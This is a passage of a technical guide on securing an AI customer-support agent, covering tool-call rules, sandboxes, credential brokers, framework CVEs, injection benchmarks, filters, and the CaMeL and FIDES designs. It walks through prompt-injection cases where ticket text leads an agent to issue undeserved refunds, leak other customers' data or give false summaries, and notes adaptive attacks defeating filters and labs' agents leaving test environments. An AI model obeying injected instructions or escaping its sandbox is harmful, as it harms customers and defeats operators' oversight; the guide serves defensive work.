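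| Rules, then a model for missing permissions | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |

Rules alone stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defense. Letting a model fill gaps in the rules raised completion by 8.5 points while attack success rose by only 0.3. This combination also took half as long as reviewing every call. The comparison covers one agent model and one benchmark, and attack success rates differ by only a couple of points between defenses, so the savings in time and reviews are more convincing than the differences in attack success.

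The rules also have to cover argument values. When the researchers removed those checks from the full system, attack success rose to 24.0%.

The second model should be able to fill gaps in the rules but never overrule a prohibition. ToolFence, for example, sends a call for review when the permission is missing but denies an explicit violation outright. Broad allow rules are just as risky, because they let calls skip the model. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had created allow rules for shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside.

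Rules are the better choice for the shop's refunds. They can compare the order, the amount and earlier refunds exactly, they give the same answer every time, and they can't be swayed by an emotional appeal in a ticket. An email needs both methods. A rule can fix the recipient, and a model can then check whether the body includes another customer's data. The rules should run first because they take less compute and leave the model fewer calls to judge. But either check can reject a call by mistake, so adding a model will also block some legitimate emails.

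An allowlist of values can't cover the Python tool, because its only argument is a program. A model can check the code for obvious problems, but the sandbox has to contain whatever the model misses. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests reviewers in a harness that can roll back a blocked command. Rollback could work for file changes inside a sandbox, but not for a refund or an email already sent.

Auto mode also limits how often the agent can try again after a block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it hands control to a person, or ends the process if no person is available. The shop's agent works through tickets unattended, so it needs a similar limit.

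## Choosing a sandbox and deciding what it may reach

The shop's Python tool runs whatever program the model writes, and checking the call beforehand cannot fully establish what that program will do. A sandbox limits the damage it can cause. How much it limits depends partly on how strongly the sandbox separates the code from the host, the machine it runs on, and partly on what the developer lets the code reach. Giving the code too much access can undo the benefit of strong separation. For example, a virtual machine that holds the shop's payment key is more dangerous than an ordinary container with no keys and no network access.

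### Six kinds of isolation

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted evaluation inside the agent's program | Memory, files, keys and network | Almost none |
| Local process with a working directory | The user account's files, the network and the kernel | Almost none |
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel, and any files the rules leave readable | Rules that differ between systems |
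| Container | The kernel and any mounted directories | An image to maintain and a container service to run |
| Small virtual machine | The hardware, through the software that runs the virtual machine | More memory, and a host that supports virtualization |
| Hosted session | Only what the application sends or connects | Usage fees, and trust in the provider |

Restricted evaluation means running the code inside the agent's own program after trying to remove the language's dangerous features. One overlooked feature can expose everything the program holds.

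Running the code in a separate process is little safer. AG2, a fork of AutoGen, has a local executor that writes the model's code to a file in a working directory and runs it in a new process. The executor can stop the process after a time limit. But the working directory is only where the program starts, so the code can still open any file that the user's account can open. AG2's *Code Execution* warns that this puts the host at risk and does not recommend it for production.

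With operating-system restrictions, the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses operations that the rules forbid. The code starts quickly and needs no separate image. A container also uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape from either. Containers rank higher here mainly because they start out safer, with none of the host's files, and the developer adds what the code needs.

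A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so escaping from it usually also requires a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine. Some providers use gVisor, which handles a program's requests to the kernel in a separate layer of software. Modal, which sells hosted sandboxes, says it uses both virtual machines and gVisor.

A hosted session runs the code on another company's machines. This protects the shop's own server, but providers differ in how they isolate one client's code from another's. *OpenAI Agents SDK Sandboxes*, a comparison of providers, lists microVMs for Vercel and Blaxel and containers for Cloudflare. A shop that sends customer data to one of these companies should confirm the current design with that company.

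OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated compute, such as virtual machines, and separate environments for users whose data must not mix. Because the shop's harness can issue refunds, model-written code needs at least a container on a separate server, and a microVM or a hosted session is better.

Environments that a framework calls sandboxes can differ in how strongly they isolate code. In the Agents SDK, a `SandboxAgent` can run with several clients, the components that create the environment. OpenAI suggests the Unix-local client for starting out on macOS or Linux. OpenAI's *Concepts* explains that this client uses a workspace on the host, while Docker and hosted clients isolate the code more strongly. If a developer copies the first example and deploys it unchanged, the agent's commands run on the same machine as the harness.

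### Files and the Docker socket

A mount makes a directory from the host or remote storage appear inside the sandbox. AG2's Docker executor mounts its working directory into the container, so anything the code writes there also appears on the host. If a developer chose the agent's project folder as the working directory, model-written code could edit the agent's source code.

OpenAI advises mounting only the inputs the agent should use. The SDK's manifest describes the files a new workspace starts with, and its paths can't be absolute or lead outside the workspace. The JavaScript version lets a developer grant access to a specific directory outside the workspace and mark it read-only. A read-only mount protects files from changes, but the code can still copy their contents, so the shop should not mount its whole customer database that way.

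The sandbox does not protect an employee who opens a script or spreadsheet from it on a laptop. OpenAI recommends reviewing such files before moving them out of the sandbox, especially when the agent could read private documents.

The Docker socket is the file through which programs send commands to the Docker service. Code that can use it can create containers with access to almost any part of the host, so sharing it with a sandbox removes most of the sandbox's protection. Teams can easily make this mistake when they run the harness itself in a container, because the harness needs Docker to start sandboxes. The harness's container then has broad power over the host, so model-written code must run outside it.

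### Network access

Network defaults differ even within one company's products. According to OpenAI, code in an OpenAI-hosted sandbox can make outbound connections unless the developer disables them or uses a template that does. Codex starts with network access off when it runs on a developer's machine.

Hosted sandboxes also have a restricted mode that accepts 1 to 100 exact host names. Subdomains and redirect destinations need their own entries. This can be inconvenient, but it avoids the risk of a broad wildcard matching hosts the user didn't intend to allow.

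An allowlist of hosts limits which services a script can contact, but not which accounts on those services receive data. If the shop allowed a popular file-sharing service, a script could upload customer records to a stranger's account there. Some tools offer finer rules. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) shows a policy for NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox that lets one program contact GitHub's API using only methods meant for reading. This makes uploads harder, though the address of a read request can still carry data.

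The rules should also cover the local machine and the private network, where companies often run services with weak authentication. When turned on, Codex's network proxy blocks these destinations by default, even if a permitted host name resolves to one of them. OpenAI calls the host name check "best-effort" because an attacker who controls a domain's DNS records might change them between the check and the connection. Where that is a concern, OpenAI recommends controls at a lower network layer.

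Many scripts need the network only to install packages. Codex's cloud version installs dependencies with network access and then, by default, runs the agent offline. A team can get the same result by building the packages into its container image.

OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates a sandbox but can reload network rules while the sandbox runs. An administrator could therefore remove access to a host during an incident without stopping every agent. This also makes it important to control who can change the network rules.

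### Credentials

Model-written code can read the environment variables in its sandbox, so any injected script can get a key stored there. AG2's sample Docker configuration includes an access token as an environment variable, which is convenient but exposes the token to the code.

In the Agents SDK, the saved sandbox state also includes the manifest's environment values by default. Marking a value as ephemeral keeps it out of saved copies, but code running in the sandbox can still read it.

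A credential broker lets code use a secret without receiving it. In OpenAI's hosted version, the code receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved host. OpenAI uses one list for the hosts the sandbox may contact and another for which of those hosts may receive the key. Docker's agent sandboxes use a similar design.

The placeholder prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. If a courier's key can both track and redirect parcels, an injected script can send a redirect request through the proxy without having the key. To prevent this, the shop would need a key that permits only tracking, or a separate tool in the harness.

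The separate tool is usually the better choice because the harness can check each call. For example, a rule can compare the parcel number in a `track_parcel` call with the order, whereas the sandbox treats a script's request to a courier only as network traffic. OpenAI recommends a function tool when the code needs the real secret for a local calculation, such as signing a request, because a placeholder can't work there.

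Removing a credential from OpenAI's vault does not stop a session that is already using it or revoke the key with the company that issued it. In an emergency, the shop has to stop the session and revoke the key separately.

### Settings for the shop's Python tool

Suppose the shop uses Python only for arithmetic, such as working out a partial refund on an order with several discounts. The harness can fetch the order and copy the relevant figures into a folder, so the code needs neither a network nor a key. AG2's Docker executor passes extra options to Docker, which makes the settings easy to show:

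```python
import os
import tempfile
from autogen.coding import DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor

ticket_dir = tempfile.mkdtemp()  # holds data for one ticket only

executor = DockerCommandLineCodeExecutor(
    image="python:3.12-slim",
    timeout=30,
    work_dir=ticket_dir,
    container_create_kwargs={
        "network_mode": "none",
        "user": f"{os.getuid()}:{os.getgid()}",
        "read_only": True,
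        "cap_drop": ["ALL"],
        "mem_limit": "512m",
        "nano_cpus": 1_000_000_000,
        "pids_limit": 64,
    },
)
```

The harness should run as an ordinary user, because the container runs under the same user ID. `read_only` blocks writes to the container's own file system, so the code can write only to the ticket's folder. `cap_drop` removes special administrative powers. The last three options limit the code to 512 megabytes of memory, one processor core and 64 processes.

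These limits keep a runaway script from slowing down other work. They do little to protect confidential data, because a script can read a small file and print it well within 30 seconds. The right values depend on the task. Analyzing large spreadsheets, for example, would require more memory.

Each ticket gets a new folder and a new container. If the agent reused them, a script from a hostile ticket could leave a file for the next customer's run, or read files left from the previous run. The harness should delete the folder and container when it closes the ticket.

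Choosing the Docker executor by name also avoids AutoGen's fallback to local execution. AG2 Classic, which contains this executor, is in maintenance mode, but other tools that use Docker can apply the same restrictions.

A shop without a spare server could use an OpenAI-hosted sandbox with network access set to `disabled`. The smallest size has one virtual processor and 1 GB of memory, and the default has two processors and 4 GB. OpenAI charges for the container separately from the model. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals, so the application should delete each session itself rather than wait for it to expire.

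### How the Agents SDK separates the harness

In April 2026, OpenAI added built-in sandbox support to the Agents SDK. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft. To counter this, it proposes separating the harness from compute, OpenAI's term for the environment where model-directed code runs.

The harness controls the run, including its saved state, while the sandbox runs commands, changes files and installs packages. When the model generates a call to run a script, the harness sends the script to the sandbox and receives the output. The payment key stays with the harness, so a script that reads every file and variable in the sandbox won't find it.

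The separation is optional. The two layers can run on the same machine or on different ones, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*. OpenAI's documentation describes running the harness inside the sandbox as acceptable for prototypes, but notes that this puts both in one boundary. The payment key would then be in the same environment as the model's code.

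A second benefit is that the harness can recover if a container fails. It still has the run's state and can continue in a new container from a snapshot, a saved copy of the workspace. But a snapshot also preserves whatever a hostile script wrote, so after a suspected injection the shop should start from its original files instead of the latest snapshot.

Resuming a session can also preserve old permissions. The runner uses a live sandbox session if the application supplies one. Otherwise, it looks for saved session state, and it creates a fresh sandbox only if it finds none. A new manifest takes full effect only in a fresh sandbox. If the shop removes a mounted folder from the manifest on Monday, a run that resumes the previous Friday's session could still have access to that folder.

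Some clients can't enforce every setting in a manifest, such as running commands as a particular user. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox clients*, such a client should fail early rather than silently ignore the setting. Developers of custom clients have to implement this fail-closed behavior themselves. OpenAI still describes sandbox agents as a beta feature, so these details may change.

### Codex's local defaults

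Under Codex's stricter defaults, commands on a developer's machine can write only to the current workspace and have no network access. The agent must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control, where a bad edit would be harder to undo.

The operating system enforces these limits on each command and any programs it starts. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and its own sandbox on Windows. On Linux it combines bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the file system, with seccomp, which blocks selected requests to the kernel.

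The workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, so "workspace only" covers slightly more than the project. Codex makes some folders in the workspace read-only, including `.git` and `.codex`, which can hold settings that affect what other programs later do outside the sandbox. The default limits apply to writing, so a team with secrets elsewhere on the machine should check separately what commands can read.

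With `network_access = true` alone, commands can contact any address. The domain rules apply only if the developer also enables `network_proxy`. Enabling the proxy alone leaves the network off.

Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container that blocks the Linux features it needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests securing the container and running Codex inside it with full access, so that the container provides all the isolation. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted code.

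The shop could adopt Codex's basic rule of a writable workspace with no network. Codex's prompt for exceptions is harder to adopt because the support agent works unattended. The agent's harness should deny requests to leave the sandbox unless someone is available to judge them.

### Where isolation has failed

Four public disclosures show failures around the sandbox, in the configuration, tools and services that connect it to the host.

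| Flaw | Affected releases | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT: writable container configuration | Before 0.4.3, when started from the configuration in the repository's top folder | 0.4.3 |
| Semantic Kernel: file transfer exposed to the model | .NET before 1.71.0; Python before 1.39.3, according to the package advisory | .NET 1.71.0; Python 1.39.3 |
| Semantic Kernel: blocklist for evaluated filters | Python before 1.39.4, under the conditions below | Python 1.39.4 |
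| AutoGen Studio: unauthenticated control connection | Some development builds; pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2 | Source code from commit b047730 onward |

A sandbox should never be able to change the files that the host uses to start or configure it. In the AutoGPT case from July 2023, code in the container could overwrite the file that configured the container. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, notes that the official Docker instructions used a different configuration file, so two people could run the same version "in Docker" with different levels of protection. AutoGPT's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.4.3.

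The first Semantic Kernel flaw was in a plugin that runs Python in a hosted sandbox. The .NET version mistakenly gave the model a function that could copy files from the sandbox to any location on the host. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on the destination for developers who call it in their own code. Even a perfectly working sandbox could not have prevented this, because the copying happened on the host. Functions that move data between the sandbox and the host therefore need their own gate.

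MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the official record, now lists 1.71.0 as the .NET version that fixes this flaw, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), a copy of the record from the day of publication, lists 1.70.0. A team that upgraded that day and never checked again might have installed the release before the fix.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists Python releases before 1.39.3 as affected, although it describes only the .NET flaw. This is probably because Microsoft found a related problem in both the .NET and Python versions, where the upload function accepted any file path on the host. Microsoft describes the new upload protections as opt-in, so upgrading alone may not restrict uploads. Teams that can't upgrade can use a function invocation filter that permits only listed paths.

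The second Semantic Kernel flaw was in how the Python version restricted the code it evaluated. It built a search filter as program code, inserted a value from the model, and relied on a blocklist to catch anything dangerous. An agent was vulnerable if it used the search plugin with the in-memory store in its default configuration and an attacker could reach it through prompt injection. Microsoft's fix allows only listed language constructs and function calls, and also restricts names and attributes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) also suggests avoiding the in-memory store in production.

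An allowlist of the few expressions a filter needs is safer than a blocklist, which has to cover every dangerous expression in a flexible language. It is safer still not to evaluate text from the model at all. A search for hotels in Paris needs to compare two pieces of text, which ordinary code can do without running either as code. Python users who upgrade to 1.39.4 or later get the listed fixes for both flaws.

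AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for trying out AutoGen agents, had a local control connection that could start programs without authenticating the caller. Its developers assumed only trusted software on the same machine could connect. But a web-browsing agent also runs on that machine, so a hostile page could reach the connection through the agent. The repaired code requires authentication and no longer lets callers specify which program to run in the connection request.

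Accounts of who was exposed differ. Microsoft stated that the vulnerable feature never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, citing its inspection of the stable release, 0.4.2.2. The Hacker News (2026) inspected two pre-releases on PyPI and found the flaw in both. A standard installation doesn't select pre-releases, so Microsoft's conclusion holds for most users but not for everyone who installed from PyPI. As of June 2026, PyPI had no fixed build, so users of the pre-releases had to switch to the fixed source code.

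Microsoft described the AutoGen Studio attack as research and reported no real-world use. It advises running browsing agents under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine, and requiring authentication even for local services. The page where the shop's employees approve refunds therefore needs a login, even if only the harness's own server can reach it.

Someone may have exploited a flaw before the team installed the upgrade. For Semantic Kernel, Microsoft recommends checking the host's logs for the whole period the vulnerable version was in use. If the logs show suspicious activity, the team should replace every credential the agent could reach.

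Laboratories' own agents also left test environments in 2026, according to disclosures by OpenAI in August and Anthropic in July.

### Harm through permitted access

Even a sandbox that enforces every rule correctly can't stop code from misusing the access it has. If the shop's script is allowed to write to a folder, it can also delete everything there. If it is allowed to read an order, an injection or a programming mistake can make it calculate the wrong refund, so the payment code has to check the amount.

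Turning off a sandbox's network access does not keep data inside it. The model reads the output of the script running there and can copy it into an email, which the email tool sends from outside the sandbox. If the script can read a folder containing 500 customers' addresses, all of them could leave this way. Giving the script only the data for the current ticket limits the loss, and checking the email's contents might catch any leak of that data.

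Remote services are also outside the sandbox's control. OpenAI distinguishes between MCP servers that the agent contacts from the sandbox's environment and remote ones that OpenAI's own service contacts. The sandbox's network rules can cover only the first kind, so a shop could disable the sandbox's network completely and still have an agent that sends customer data to a remote MCP server.

Codex's web search is a similar exception that lets text in. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, even when commands have no network access. Using the index reduces exposure to newly planted pages, but OpenAI still tells developers to treat the results as untrusted.

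The shop should therefore record where each tool runs. For any tool that runs outside the sandbox, whether in the harness or on someone else's server, the shop has to rely on approval gates, rules on the tool's arguments, and narrow permissions on the account it uses.

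## Following injected instructions through each control

Suppose a stranger opens a ticket about a cracked kettle and adds instructions for the agent below the complaint. The agent calls `read_ticket` with the ticket number. The tool is on the agent's list, and any reviewer would approve the call because reading a ticket is harmless. The harness then adds the whole ticket to the conversation, although the approval covered only the ticket number. Unless the developer has added a control for returned data, nothing checks the text before the model reads it.

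Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives a similar example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A person reading the hostile report would notice an ordinary bug followed by an odd footer, but the model receives one string, and nothing in its format separates the bug description from the injected instructions.

### How often models attempt the injected action

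In Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models, the injections presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. The averages mentioned earlier, 60.3% for the 12 cost-optimized models and 18.9% for the 15 flagships, are the rates at which models attempted that action. The test blocked any real effect, so these rates don't measure breaches. Individual rates ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and both groups included models with unusually high rates.

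The wording of an injection matters a great deal. For some models, Mellafe Zuvic also reports results for a crude injection that demanded the same action without connecting it to the task:

| Model | Attempts after a crude injection | Attempts after one that fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

A team that tests its agent only with crude injections could therefore conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

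Newer flagship models can do much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark. With no added defense, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model also completed just 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions.

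The zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the model is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark's attacks may be too easy to resist, and that in a large public competition where attackers could adapt, attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. Attacks also succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex test described earlier.

A low success rate still matters when an attacker can easily try again. If each hostile ticket had a 1.5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who opened 100 tickets would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

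### Five outcomes for the shop

The table follows five things an injected instruction could try to achieve. As in earlier sections, the agent can refund only the ticket's order, up to $200, and email only the ticket's customer. A person reviews emails, scripts and refunds above $50. The sandbox has no network access, and a filter searches tool results for hostile instructions. Each cell describes the information that reaches the control.

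| Outcome | Argument rule | Reviewer | Sandbox | Result filter | Best chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to another account | An order or card that isn't allowed | Nothing, if the rule runs first | Nothing | The ticket text | Argument rule |
| $40 refund to the right card that the shop doesn't owe | A permitted order and amount | Nothing, because the amount is under $50 | Nothing | A complaint, perhaps with no instructions | Proof of damage, checked by a person |
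| Another customer's address emailed to the ticket's customer | A permitted recipient | The email, if the screen shows all of it | Nothing, unless a script read the data | The ticket text and the other customer's record | A limit on order lookups; possibly the reviewer or filter |
| Script that tries to send data out | One argument containing a program | The code | An attempted connection | The ticket text, and later the script's output | Sandbox |
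| False answer to the user | No tool call | No approval request | Nothing | The ticket text | Filter, if it recognizes the instruction |

The argument rule handles the first outcome well. If the refund tool takes no card number, as recommended earlier, the attacker can redirect the money only by naming another order, and the rule rejects any order that doesn't belong to the ticket.

The second is much harder to stop. A dishonest customer doesn't need an injection, because a false claim that the kettle arrived cracked may be enough, and it contains no hostile instruction for the filter to find. Lowering the $50 threshold would send the refund to a reviewer, but the reviewer would need a photo or the returned kettle to judge the claim. For small amounts, the shop may reasonably decide that checking would cost more than the losses.

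In the third case, the mistake happens before the agent writes the email. The Semantic Kernel filter shown earlier lets `find_order` run with any order number, on the assumption that lookups are harmless. An injected instruction could use it to fetch a stranger's address, which the agent could then send to a permitted recipient. Restricting `find_order` to the refund tool's list of orders would prevent that lookup. The reviewer is a weaker safeguard because people often approve violations even when they have the full arguments.

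The sandbox's network settings stop the fourth outcome, but only for direct connections, since a script's output can still leave in an email.

The false answer needs no tool. For example, an employee might ask the agent to summarize the day's tickets, and a hostile ticket might lead the agent to report that someone has already checked a suspicious claim. Mellafe Zuvic notes that ScopeGate doesn't restrict text that goes back to a user, and neither does any other control on tool calls. If the employee then approves a refund because of the summary, the approval gate has failed too. The employee should check the ticket and the shop's records before approving.

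### Filters on the returned text

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes three common ways that filters detect injected instructions: searching for known phrases, using a classifier trained on examples of attacks, and comparing the text with a store of past attacks. Some filters try to remove only the suspicious passages so that the agent can still read the rest.

Phrase matching detects blatant attacks better than subtle ones. Munirathinam tested the phrase-matching part of prompt-shield, an open-source filter, on 8,276 attacks from three collections not used in its design. It detected about 92% of the attacks that openly overrode instructions and about 99% of those that asked the model to send data out of the system. It detected between 35% and 45% of subtler injections in documents and tool results.

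Harmless text can also look hostile. A customer who writes "please ignore my last message, the kettle was fine" is correcting a mistake, but the sentence resembles an attack. The NotInject test set contains 339 harmless requests with similar wording, and the phrase matcher wrongly flagged 0.9% of them. Adding a detector for reworded attacks raised this to 3.8%, or ten more false positives. The same detector added none on another test with 56 harmless samples, so a filter's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless text the tester chooses.

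Suppose the agent reads 200 tickets a day, two of which contain subtle injections. At the phrase matcher's rates, the filter would catch an average of 0.8 injections a day and wrongly flag 1.8 harmless tickets. Adding the extra detector would raise the false alarms to about 7.5. Real tickets probably contain fewer misleading phrases than NotInject, so these false-alarm estimates are likely to be high. If the filter blocks flagged tickets, a person has to handle each one, or an honest customer gets no reply.

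Some filters do far better in published comparisons. When Li and colleagues tested the PromptArmor filter with Qwen3-max, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.8%, and the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But 60.3% of AgentLAB's multi-step attacks still succeeded, probably because no single record has to look hostile.

Filters also can't determine whether a value is authorized. In the earlier BillPay example, a message that changes the recipient may read like a normal correction, so a filter could easily miss it.

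Published scores are also weak evidence of how a filter performs against an attacker who has studied it. Munirathinam summarizes one study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight published defenses against indirect injection, with success rates above 50%. A later study of twelve published defenses reported rates above 90%. In Munirathinam's own small test, the detector for reworded attacks caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none when the attacker knew how it scored text.

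Combining detectors may help. Twenty attacks adapted to one of prompt-shield's other detectors reduced that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but the complete filter still caught all 20. Those attacks targeted only that detector, so the result doesn't show how well the complete filter would do against attacks aimed at all of it. Because prompt-shield's code is public, an attacker can practice on their own copy.

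A filter is still worth having against false answers, which no gate on tool calls can stop, but it shouldn't be the only protection for refunds or customer data.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Information-flow designs don't try to recognize hostile text. They record where each piece of data came from and limit what untrusted data can influence. CaMeL, a research design published in 2025, divides the work between two models. In the support agent, it would work like this:

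1. A planning model receives the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, but no tickets. It writes a short program for the task.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable. The planning model never reads these values.
3. When the task requires someone to interpret a ticket, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
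4. The interpreter tracks which sources contributed to each value. Before every tool call, it checks the arguments and their sources against the shop's policy.

A simplified program for the kettle might be:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("T-1093")
order = find_order("4417")
damaged = ask_isolated_model(
    "Does the customer report damage?", ticket, answer_type=bool
)
if damaged:
    issue_refund("4417", order["total_cents"])
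```

The ticket can't make the program email a stranger, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the ticket. It can still affect the answer to the question about damage, which determines whether the program issues the refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because the refund was already part of the plan. The undeserved $40 refund would get through unless the policy required better evidence than the customer's word.

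A hostile document can't add a new action to a fixed plan, but its data can still end up in a permitted action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of a document that changes an email's recipient. The policy check in step 4 is meant to catch this. For the shop, it could block data from order 5120 from going to anyone except that order's customer, which would stop the third outcome in the table.

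*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger drop in task performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, after excluding tasks that no agent could complete as written. Putting CaMeL on every agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran these tests without any data policies, which could block more tasks.

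Li and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tested CaMeL with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded, but completion of clean tasks fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and running time rose to 12.95 times that of the undefended agent. They were promoting ToolFence, a competing design, so the comparison deserves some caution. CaMeL's protection was weaker on a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, where 12.3% of attacks succeeded, probably because the planning model has to take those descriptions as trusted input.

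Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the model had to commit to a plan before reading the data. If the kettle ticket also mentions a wrong delivery address, an ordinary agent can look up the parcel next, but a CaMeL agent can do that only if its program already includes the step. The developer also has to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model must write code for results it will never read.

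CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents that looked up job applicants in a database and sent a summary to a colleague. The main agent treated a hostile database entry as untrusted data, then included it in its instructions to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated everything in its instructions as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The shop would have the same problem if its main agent put ticket text into a request to a refund specialist.

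The researchers' fix gives each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and keeps all tool output out of the first. On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. The interpreter can still fail to track some indirect influences, such as a value that depends on which branch of the program ran, so the current code doesn't fully enforce the separation.

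### FIDES labels what the agent reads

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) lets the agent choose one step at a time, without requiring a complete plan in advance. As the agent works, FIDES keeps a label on the conversation that records integrity, meaning whether the content is trusted, and confidentiality, meaning how private it is.

In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combining two pieces of data gives the result the more restrictive value of each part:

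(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

If the agent reads a customer's order and then a stranger's ticket, its whole conversation is treated as both private and untrusted. A rule can then block refunds, because the untrusted text may have influenced the request, or public posts, because they might contain private data.

On its own, this method would block too much, because one hostile ticket makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore checks each result before adding it to the conversation. If adding the result would make the label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that variable to a tool without reading its contents. For example, it could forward a ticket to an employee without the ticket's text affecting who receives it.

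When the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask an isolated model with no tools. The developer can also restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it. A free-text answer remains restricted because it could contain a new injection. As with CaMeL, a misleading ticket can still lead to the wrong yes-or-no answer.

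Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded without rules on tool calls and none succeeded with them. The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the main benefit of the hidden variables is that the agent can still complete more of its tasks. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

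| Task suite | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the performance lost to the rules in three suites but made performance worse in the fourth, travel. Most travel tools could run on untrusted data, so the hidden variables mainly gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes. A better model helps, and with o1 and without the rules, FIDES performed only 6.3% worse than the ordinary agent.

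Some of the remaining failures are by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES should prevent when the file is untrusted. Support work has the same problem, because the ticket that gives the reason for the refund is also untrusted.

The test's labels favored FIDES. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could come from a field mistakenly marked as trusted. A shop has to choose its own labels and could mistakenly trust a field that strangers can edit, such as the name on a customer's account. The tested version also left out the restricted answers, so the results don't show how well those work.

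FIDES doesn't stop every false answer either. An email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary, and the isolated model might follow it. The agent would then send that empty summary to the intended recipient. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring every argument to come from trusted data, but an agent under that stricter rule couldn't send anyone a summary of untrusted emails.

### What Microsoft Agent Framework ships

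Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework's core Python package in version 1.3.0. It is experimental and off until the developer attaches a `SecureAgentConfig` object to the agent. According to Microsoft's documentation, a .NET version is coming, and .NET developers should rely on approval for high-risk tools until then. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* discusses prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI and MCP.

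The OpenAI Agents SDK lets a developer attach the result filter described earlier, which is also opt-in. CaMeL and CAGE are research designs, so a team that wants either would have to build it into its own harness.

Once a developer has attached the FIDES object, these defaults apply:

| Setting | Default | Effect in the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | `True` | The main model receives a reference instead of the ticket text |
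| `default_integrity` | Untrusted | Output from a tool without a label counts as untrusted |
| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Output from a tool without a label counts as safe to publish |
| `block_on_violation` | `True` | A call that breaks a rule doesn't run |
| `approval_on_violation` | `False` | If turned on, the call goes to a person instead |
| `quarantine_chat_client` | None | The isolated model returns placeholder text until the developer supplies a real model |

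The integrity default fails closed, as Microsoft says, but the confidentiality default fails open. If nobody labels the output of `find_order`, customers' addresses count as public, so limits on private data won't stop the agent from sending them. The shop should label every tool that returns customer records or change the confidentiality default.

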